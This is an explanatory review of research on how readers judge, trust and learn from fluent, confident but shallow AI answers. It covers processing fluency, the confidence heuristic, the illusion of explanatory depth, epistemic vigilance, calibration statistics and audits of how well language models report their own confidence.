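# How People Judge, Trust and Learn from Confident but Shallow AI Answers

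## What a shallow answer is and what it means to trust it correctly

Language models are computer programs that produce text. Many people now ask them questions they once typed into a search engine or took to a doctor, a teacher or a friend. An AI answer is a language model's reply to a question, shown either in a chatbot or above a list of search results. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. AI answers tend to read well and sound sure, whether or not they are right. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study how readers judge these answers, when they act on them and what they learn from them. Some of the vocabulary in this research comes from older work on autopilots and factory controls, and a simple household example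 can introduce most of the terms.

### One question, three answers

A cook asks, "Can I refreeze thawed chicken?" Suppose that three AI systems give these invented replies.

- The full answer: "Yes, if it thawed in the refrigerator, though it will be a little drier. If you used cold water or a microwave, cook it first. If it stood out for over two hours, or over one hour on a day above 90 °F, don't refreeze it. Freezing only makes bacteria dormant, and they multiply again once the meat warms. The US Department of Agriculture has a page on this."
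- The shallow answer: "Yes. Chicken that thawed in the refrigerator is safe to refreeze."
- The wrong answer: "Yes. Freezing kills bacteria, so thawed chicken is safe to refreeze however you thawed it."

The full answer agrees with USDA's *Freezing and Food Safety* on the time limits and the dormant microbes, and with Illinois Extension's *Thawing Food* on cooking meat that thawed in water or a microwave. The wrong answer repeats a popular belief that the food microbiologist Julian Cox corrects in an article by Duong (2026), *Why freezing food doesn't kill bacteria*. Cox says that freezing may reduce the number of bacteria or merely halt them, and that *Salmonella* can survive for long periods in frozen food.

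All three replies have high fluency, meaning they are easy to take in, whether or not they are true. Their expressed confidence, or how sure their wording sounds, is also much the same, since each opens with a flat "Yes". Some systems also attach a number, which can mislead just as the wording can. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which human teams played with AI partners. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI partner answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%.

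Model confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being right. Users normally do not see it, but researchers can sometimes extract it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions, took the model's probability for each of the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled the four figures to sum to one. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". In a made-up example from the paper, a model assigns a probability of only 0.46 to its wrong answer, while a person who has read the model's explanation assigns 0.95.

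Mahmud Omar, a research scientist at Mount Sinai Medical Center, observes in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* that an unsure doctor will pause or order another test, whereas a language model delivers a wrong answer "with the exact same confidence as the right one". This common complaint is fair about expressed confidence, but it may not be true of model confidence, which tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues. The models therefore contained some information about whether their answers were right that was missing from the text readers saw.

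A shallow answer gives a conclusion without the reasons, limits, disagreements or sources that a reader needs to test or use it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes much the same thing as an answer in finished form, with no visible trace of uncertainty, conflict or evidence. A long answer can also be shallow, such as a page of smooth prose about chicken that omits the two-hour limit and the microwave.

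### False belief and thin understanding

Someone who believes the wrong answer may leave a chicken on the counter all afternoon, refreeze it and later serve it undercooked. Someone who believes the shallow answer has a true belief, which is all she needs for tonight's chicken. But she can't use it to work out what to do next week if she thaws another chicken in the microwave, or if the power fails overnight and she finds the freezer half warm. After a power failure, the USDA says, food can be refrozen if it still has ice crystals or is as cold as a refrigerator.

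Philosophers make a similar distinction between knowledge and understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know a single fact with little effort and in isolation, while understanding seems to require a grasp of how things depend on one another. The philosopher Alison Hills makes this requirement fairly demanding. On her account, a person can accept on somebody's word that giving to charity is right *because* we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a vague idea of how the two claims connect. Understanding also requires the ability to draw further inferences from the connection. If Hills is right, adding one sentence of explanation to the shallow answer would not guarantee understanding either, because the cook might still be unable to handle the microwave.

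Some people dispute that understanding is so hard to pass on. If you ask a colleague why she is late and she replies "traffic", she seems to have passed on her understanding in one word, just as she might tell you the time of a train. Those who use this example argue that this works when the listener already has the right concepts. Likewise, a food microbiologist who reads the shallow answer about the chicken loses little, because she can fill in the facts about the dormant bacteria and the time limit. Whether an answer is too shallow to build on therefore depends partly on the reader, and a researcher who scores the text alone can only estimate it.

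People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation may still resolve someone's perplexity. Of the two short replies about chicken, only the wrong one gives any reason, so it could easily leave the cook feeling better informed than the true one does.

The two failings need different remedies. A more accurate model would produce fewer false beliefs, but it could still give bare conclusions. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, similarly argue that accurate and fluent output may not give users adequate grounds to rely on it, check it or dispute it. Beyond accuracy, they ask that a system signal the limits of its competence in the case at hand, let users inspect and contest the basis of an answer, and treat users as people with relevant knowledge of their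 own. A citation alone does not meet these requirements, because the reader must also be able to tell whether the source supports the specific claim. Their framework sets out principles but no scoring rubric.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In ordinary speech, "I trust it" can mean that I think well of a system or that I do what it suggests. Research separates trust, which is a state of the user, from reliance, which is acting on an answer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, distinguishes the user's trust from trustworthiness, which depends on the system's own properties, such as competence and reliability.

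The usual reference for these distinctions is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review concerned with machines that people supervise, published almost two decades before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.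 An operator may therefore trust a controller but have no time to engage it. People may also rely on a machine without fully trusting it, which is probably more familiar to chatbot users, since a person in a hurry may copy an answer that she half doubts.

There is more evidence that the steps in this chain are loosely connected. In a preregistered experiment with 500 participants, Zhou and colleagues found that structured information about the risks of language models lowered trust in them for health questions but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on them.

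Lee and See took the idea of calibration from earlier work on automation, including a 1987 paper by Muir, and gave it the form that later writers use. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do; overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Summaries often leave out two refinements that matter a good deal for AI answers, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When it is poor, a large difference in the machine's performance produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. A cook who trusts a chatbot "about 80%" on everything from poultry to tax law may have the right average level of trust but hardly any specificity. For a reader judging a single answer, calibrated trust rises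 and falls with the system's actual reliability on that question.

Overreliance means following a wrong AI answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses the terms. They descend from what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the misuse and disuse of automation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, and they extend the term to include handing a decision to a system when one should not.

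The trivia tournaments show how researchers can observe both overreliance and underreliance. Each team agreed on an answer without help, saw suggestions from two AI partners, then gave a final answer. A team overrelied if it dropped a right answer for a wrong suggestion, and underrelied if it kept a wrong answer despite a right suggestion. Gor and colleagues reported rates of 1.7% for overreliance and 3.9% for underreliance. Their players were experienced competitors, who are not typical of people asking AI everyday questions.

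Karnatak and colleagues point out that this kind of behavioural score is the same whether a user accepts a correct output after weighing the evidence or because the interface encourages deference regardless of quality. So a cook who accepts the correct but shallow answer without question counts as relying on AI well. Most experiments define overreliance in a way that captures false belief but not thin understanding, which a researcher can detect only by asking the cook about the microwave.

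### Two measures of a reader's confidence

Calibration also has a narrower, statistical meaning than the one Lee and See use. It is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. Here, a reader's confidence is the probability she gives that an AI answer is correct. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure each with a standard statistic.

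Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by the confidence that the reader gave them, finds the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, takes the difference without regard to sign, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

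Zero is perfect. Because the sign drops out, the figure alone does not reveal whether a reader was too sure or not sure enough.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To calculate it, the researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong one and finds the share of pairs in which the right answer received more confidence, counting each tie as half. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print has no term for ties, so taken literally it would give a reader who was equally confident in every answer an AUC of 0 instead of the conventional 0.5. An AUC of 1 means that every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that the reader tended to be more confident in the wrong answers.

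Now take ten AI answers, of which six are right and four wrong, and three readers who do not know which are which.

| Reader | Confidence given | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% to all ten | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% to all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 80% to five (four of them right), 40% to five (two of them right) | 0 | 17/24, about 0.71 |

Reader A has a single group, with confidence of 0.9 and accuracy of 0.6, so the error is 0.30. Reader B's confidence of 0.6 matches the accuracy, so the error is zero. Reader C has two groups, one with confidence of 0.8 and four out of five correct, and the other with confidence of 0.4 and two out of five correct. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the error is also zero.

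AUC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and counts a tie as half. Readers A and B tie on every pair, so each scores 12 out of 24. Reader C gave high confidence to four right answers and one wrong one, and low confidence to two right answers and three wrong ones. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs and lower confidence in 2 × 1 = 2. The other ten pairs are ties and add five, for a total of 17 out of 24.

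Reader B is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which answers are wrong. Suppose that each reader follows any answer that seems more likely right than wrong. A and B both follow all ten, including the four wrong ones. C follows five, of which one is wrong. For the other five, C can look further or suspend judgement, which means saying "I don't know" even though an answer is available. Two of those five are right, so C may miss them. If the stakes rise and readers follow only answers they consider at least 70% likely to be right, A still follows all ten, B follows none, and C still follows the same five. Calibration makes B more cautious than A but does not help B sort right answers from wrong ones.

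B's perfect score also depends on the share of right answers staying at six in ten. On a harder set with three right out of ten, the same flat 60% would produce an error of 0.30, as bad as A's. A reader can also discriminate well without being calibrated. One who gave 95% to the six right answers and 75% to the four wrong ones would have an AUC of 1 and an error of 0.33, worse than A's. This reader trusts the wrong answers far too much, but would only need to learn to distrust any answer they rated below 90%.

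In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, model confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while readers who saw only the models' ordinary explanations did little better than chance.

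## Why fluent and confident answers are believed: the psychological theory

A reader who cannot check an AI answer usually has only its wording to judge it by. Most of the theory about how people make such judgments is older than chatbots and comes from philosophy and from experiments with trivia statements, stock tips, courtroom witnesses and everyday objects such as zippers. It suggests why a cook might believe an AI answer that freezing kills bacteria, not look it up, and come away feeling that she understands freezing.

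### Text that is easy to read

Fluency, which psychologists often call "processing fluency", depends on many things that have no bearing on whether a statement is true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

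Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had participants rate the truth of forty statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". In a later session participants rated twenty of them again, mixed with twenty new ones, and judged the repeated statements more likely to be true. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes two ways this can happen. People may remember hearing a statement and count that in its favour, or they may not remember it but find it easy to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. Begg and colleagues tested the two explanations in 1992 by telling participants that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice false, or the reverse. Participants later judged the old "false" statements true more often than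 new ones. If they had remembered the labels, they would have rejected those statements, so ease seems the better explanation.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether ease of reading affects belief without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the easily read statements true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for repetition in Dechêne and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies. Rhyme has a similar effect. People found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

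Fluency seems to increase belief more when it is unexpected. Hansen and colleagues found especially strong effects when an easy statement followed a run of harder ones. Someone who reads chatbot prose all day expects it to read well, so fluency may make the hundredth answer less persuasive than it made the first. The effect may be strongest when a smooth AI answer appears beside a clumsy forum post or a badly laid out government leaflet.

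Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested how needlessly difficult wording affects readers' judgments. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates he polled, 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He took application essays for graduate study in English and replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Seventy-one students each read one version, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original essays averaged 0.67, versions with every third eligible word replaced averaged −0.17, and versions with every eligible word replaced averaged −2.1. Because thesaurus substitutions can also ruin a sentence, he ran another test in which he replaced long words in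 a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author of the simpler version more intelligent (4.80 against 4.26 out of 7).

This evidence is fairly weak. The five experiments had between 27 and 85 participants, all from one university. Oppenheimer reports the admissions result as significant at the 5% level, but the test statistic he prints corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The correlation between complexity and rating is significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly. Participants also rated the merits of an author, which is not quite the same as judging whether what the author wrote is true.

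Oppenheimer's last experiment is perhaps the most relevant to AI. Students who read an essay printed with low toner rated its author *more* intelligent than students who read a clean copy did (5.0 against 4.0). He argues that people discount difficulty when its cause is obvious, and overcorrect.

Fluency theory predicts that the same claim will seem truer in an AI's well-ordered prose than in awkward prose, mainly to readers who know little about the subject. If people discount ease of reading as they do difficulty, readers who attribute that ease to the chatbot should give it less weight, and may trust the answer too little.

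### The confident adviser

Price and Stone (2004) use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In all three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students compared a reasonably well calibrated financial adviser with an overconfident one, and tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University (2001), describing what appears to be the same work, reported that two thirds of the students would rather hire that adviser. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also influenced how many correct calls students thought the adviser had made. Confidence doesn't change whether a call is correct. If one adviser gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and another gives it 95%, both have called the direction correctly if it rises.

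*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed that confident witnesses can lose their advantage in credibility. In the first study, described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. They generally found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than an unsure one, but when the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, they found the sure witness less credible. In a second study, 103 participants compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistakes were not about the accident, but they showed whose confidence was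 the better guide to accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments of this kind that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match.

People who see no errors should therefore keep believing the confident adviser. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this by having participants guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was always right or always wrong, and who expressed either high (95% on average) or low (30%) confidence. They measured reliance as how far participants moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two.

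When participants received free feedback after each of five photographs, they rated the confident but inaccurate adviser lowest, and an adviser's confidence did not reliably affect how far they moved their estimates towards the advice. Without feedback, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, whether or not the advice was right. Other participants could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they stood to win, and they also moved further towards confident advisers (77% against 54%). Confidence also discouraged checking. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

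In the same experiment, participants without feedback rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible than participants with feedback did (3.54 against 4.41), but they relied on the advice about as much. They seem to have had doubts about the adviser without acting on them.

A cook who asks a chatbot about chicken is mostly in the position of the participants without feedback. If she refreezes the meat and nobody falls ill, she learns almost nothing about whether the answer was right. The confidence heuristic predicts that assured wording will make her rely on the answer more and check it less. Based on the witness experiments, an assured system should lose more credibility than a hedged one once she notices an error. Some readers may be skeptical before they notice any error. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers saw moderately confident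 advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, and advisers could seem more expert by varying their confidence between predictions, even if this lowered their average confidence. A chatbot that opens every answer with an unqualified "Yes" gives readers no such variation.

### Knowing how a zipper works

Fluency and confidence explain why someone might believe an answer, but not why a true but shallow answer should leave her satisfied with her own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiment on this, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran in 2002. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required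 knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Across variations of this procedure, people claimed less understanding after trying to explain than before.

People tend to overrate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. It differs from general overconfidence because people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers one reason. "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?" or "How do its parts produce what it does?", and people may answer the first question because it is easier. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel that she knows how Bluetooth works, and a cook who knows that she may refreeze chicken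 thawed in the refrigerator may feel that she knows why.

The usual explanation of the effect is that trying to explain a zipper exposes the gaps in what you know about zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) casts some doubt on this. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. In all three preregistered experiments, ratings also fell for things people had not tried to explain. After trying to explain a zipper, participants even reported knowing less about how snow forms. People may be generalising a feeling of ignorance rather than finding particular gaps. Self-ratings often drop the second time anyway, so the later two experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing. However, more people dropped out of some groups than others, which could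 have biased the comparison.

Shallow understanding may not be so bad in itself. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. It suggests that scientists may not be so different, and that science works because they learn to draw on what other people understand. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete and asks whether that alone means scientists have an illusion of understanding. Heck thinks they can avoid it by treating every explanation as provisional. On this view, the cook can take the shallow answer as a rule of thumb without any illusion, as long as she doesn't think it has taught her how freezing works.

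*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overrate their understanding when someone explains a thing to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may believe they "know" whatever a search engine or an AI system can easily supply, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This argument draws on earlier research, not on an experiment with AI answers, but it can be tested. If the argument holds, people who read a shallow answer, even a correct one, should rate their understanding higher than their scores on questions about the mechanism justify, and should lower their ratings when asked to explain it.

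### Clarity as a reason to stop

Nobody can investigate everything fully, so people need a rough sign that they have thought enough. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, proposes that we take confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity, meaning the *feeling* of understanding, as a signal that we may stop. Anyone who can produce that feeling in readers can therefore end their inquiry before they find the flaws.

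Nguyen starts from real understanding to work out how someone might fake the feeling of it. When people come to understand something, they see how scattered facts connect. They can then easily sort new cases, produce explanations and share them. A conspiracy theory can offer all of this. It explains any event in terms of one hidden struggle, and its inventor can design it to be satisfying because it doesn't have to be accurate. A believer in a flat Earth told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable". Nguyen's other main example is the single number, such as the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Nobody designed the index to deceive, but it can seem to settle a complicated question. A chatbot that gives tidy, complete-looking answers could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

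Nguyen ran no experiments and presents his view as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. He draws much of his support from the fluency research. He allows that readers may find it implausible that ease alone would end an important inquiry, so he puts more weight on the full feeling of understanding. The nearest experimental support is probably Sah and colleagues' finding that people checked confident advisers less, although an adviser can be confident without being clear. If Nguyen's hypothesis holds for AI, people will stop searching sooner after a clear answer than after a confusing one with the same content, even when they have time to continue.

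### Why the cues work better between people

It is reasonable to judge a speaker by fluency and confidence. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, observes that without AI a novice's essay typically reads like a novice's essay. Writing clearly about food safety, for example, used to require some knowledge of it. Overconfidence can also backfire, as it did for the witnesses in the transcripts when their mistakes came out. But that risk does not always deter people. In the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and competition made them even more overconfident.

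A language model produces fluent, assured prose at almost no extra cost, whatever it has to say. Some invented figures show what this does to the cue. Suppose that people sound fluent and sure 90% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong, and that six answers in ten are right. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a fluent, assured answer is right is

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 ÷ 0.66, or about 82%.

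Now suppose a model sounds fluent and sure 99% of the time in either case. The same calculation gives 60%, which the reader could have assumed before reading the answer.

Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to defend reliance on fluency. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. Then a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false as long as most of the statements a person has encountered are true. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, participants judged about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of repeated statements are true, people who judge them this way will be right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, compared with 50% if they guessed at random.

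This defence gives limited reassurance to someone reading AI answers. If true and false statements are equally fluent, fluency cannot help her tell them apart, and trusting it works only because most statements are true. She would be right 90% of the time if she called every statement true, but like Reader B in the previous section, she would not be sorting right answers from wrong ones. Reber and Unkelbach do give a reason why true statements might be more fluent in practice. A pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people should encounter the true figure more often. But a model can state a false height just as fluently.

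A chatbot's errors can damage its maker's reputation, but the penalty is weaker than for a witness whose mistake is exposed in court. Most chatbot errors occur in private conversations, where the user may never notice them and other users cannot see them.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers some early evidence of how readers judge fluent but wrong answers. Evaluators scored answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The scoring method also changed between rounds, so the difficulty of the tasks may not fully explain this shift.

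### Epistemic vigilance

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people are much harder to fool than this suggests. Their argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would gain by misleading them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. People still listen, so they must have ways of filtering what others tell them. Mercier and Sperber call this capacity epistemic vigilance. Listeners check a claim against what they already believe, and they keep track of who has proved competent and honest.

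Several of the experiments above fit this view quite well. Mock jurors turned against the confident witness after a single error, and participants with free feedback judged their advisers largely by accuracy. People can even unlearn the link between fluency and truth. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, some participants were trained on statements that were false when easy to read and true when hard to read. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often. The reversal carried over from colour contrast to repetition, so they had apparently learned about ease in general, not just about colours.

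In all these cases, though, people had some way to find out what was true. Unkelbach's trainees saw statements whose truth they already knew, such as "A day has 24 h." Nguyen points out that some fields offer no such test. Bad theories of bridge-building lead to collapsed bridges, but a layperson has no comparable check on a claim about morality or climate science. Listeners who watch for dishonest motives may also find nothing suspicious in a language model's error, since the model need not gain anything from it.

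The two views lead to different expectations about AI answers. The table's middle column gives a strong version of the view that readers rely on surface cues. Few researchers would defend every row, and Tenney and colleagues would reject the third.

| Situation | If surface cues dominate | If vigilance dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers are equally well written | Readers believe both about equally | Readers doubt claims that clash with what they know, so the better informed do better |
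| The wording becomes more assured but the content stays the same | Belief and reliance rise | They rise only until readers learn that assurance does not track accuracy |
| Readers see the system make mistakes | Reliance barely changes | Reliance falls, and most for the most assured system |
| Readers can check an answer cheaply | They check clear, confident answers least | They check most when an answer is implausible or the stakes are high |
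| An answer is right but shallow | Readers feel they understand more than they do | Readers notice that reasons are missing and ask for them |

Under both views, a newcomer who knows little about the subject and gets no feedback should judge an answer by its wording, so an experiment that shows newcomers a few AI answers and never tells them which were right cannot distinguish the two views. Experiments that vary what readers already know, let them check the answers, or show them the system's mistakes over time are more informative. A vigilant reader, who checks new claims against her existing beliefs, will sometimes reject a correct answer because one of those beliefs is false. Under Mercier and Sperber's view, vigilance should therefore cause some underreliance as well as protect against error.

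## Audits of AI answers: how overconfident and how shallow they are

Confidence and polish can mislead readers only if wrong or thin AI answers also have those qualities. Researchers can check whether they do, without involving readers, by grading a set of answers and comparing the grades with the model's confidence or the sources it cites. For models in use in late 2026, the criticism that they are overconfident is about half right. The best models make far fewer errors than their predecessors, and when asked for a probability, they usually give a higher one for right answers than for wrong ones. But they still often give a wrong answer when they could have declined, and their ordinary replies don't include the probability. Shallowness is harder to assess because few audits measure it.

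### Asking a model how sure it is

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easy for them, all but one model were underconfident. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which someone of a given sex who had already reached a certain age would die, and to estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They compared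 these estimates with the real chances from US life tables. On average, the models' estimates were too high for the one-year range (34.2%, against a real chance of 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year range (80.5%, against 92.0%).

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder or easier. If so, the "nine points overconfident" figure depends on the test as well as the model, and a harder test would have produced a larger figure. Some models adjusted their confidence much better than others. In the lifespan task, the correlation between stated and real chances averaged 0.94 for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and 0.48 for the rest.

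ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, several of them more recent, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were ones that no model could be expected to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model chose one of four options and stated a probability. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% can expect

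0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident in all four question categories. The five worst models all scored above 0.1875.

That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the Brier score depends on discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) as well as calibration. A model that gave 70% confidence every time and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but still score 0.21. The worst score, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, is harder to excuse. Giving 50% confidence on every question scores 0.25 whatever the accuracy, so a user would have done better to replace all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures with 50%.

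*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports strong discrimination in two recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered the same 99 trivia questions and gave a probability for each answer. The AUC was 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, compared with the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues found in older models, using other questions and methods. The new figures rest on only eight errors by one model and nine by the other, so a few questions could change them a good deal.

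When the researchers asked for the confidence again in different but equivalent words, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. Such a probability is therefore better not treated as a fixed property of the answer. Asking the question again was also a poor check, because in six of the 17 errors all three further attempts repeated the mistake.

Meyer and colleagues also checked the marking by hand and found seven right answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. In one case, a model's answer of eight Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors was correct, but the answer key listed ten. A confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so an audit that doesn't check its answer key will tend to exaggerate how overconfident models are.

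Models seem worse at telling which problems they can solve when the problems are at the edge of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its probability of settling each one. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates separated the conjectures it settled from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.714. A high AUC was harder to reach because the selection left out problems that the model rated as hopeless.

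All these studies measure a number that a researcher asked for, and calibration research has mostly not studied the wording of ordinary replies. In the study by Michael and colleagues, models hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure" 54 times, and the researchers had no rule for scoring these hedges and left those responses out.

### Confidence in its own answer

A user who doubts a reply may ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that this is a poor way to ask. They asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, how confident they were in a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question. They presented the answer in two ways, as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message.

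The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The models were also less well calibrated when the answer appeared as their own. The researchers put forward all four options in turn, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and many of the model's "own" answers must have been ones it would not have chosen. The extra confidence therefore seems to come from where the text appears in the conversation, not from any reasoning that led to the answer.

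With these models, a user would get a better calibrated confidence figure by presenting the answer as her own and asking about it. But the effect varied widely, from under 2 points for one model and method to 46 for another. All six models are fairly small and some date from 2024, so the result may not hold for the large commercial systems most people use.

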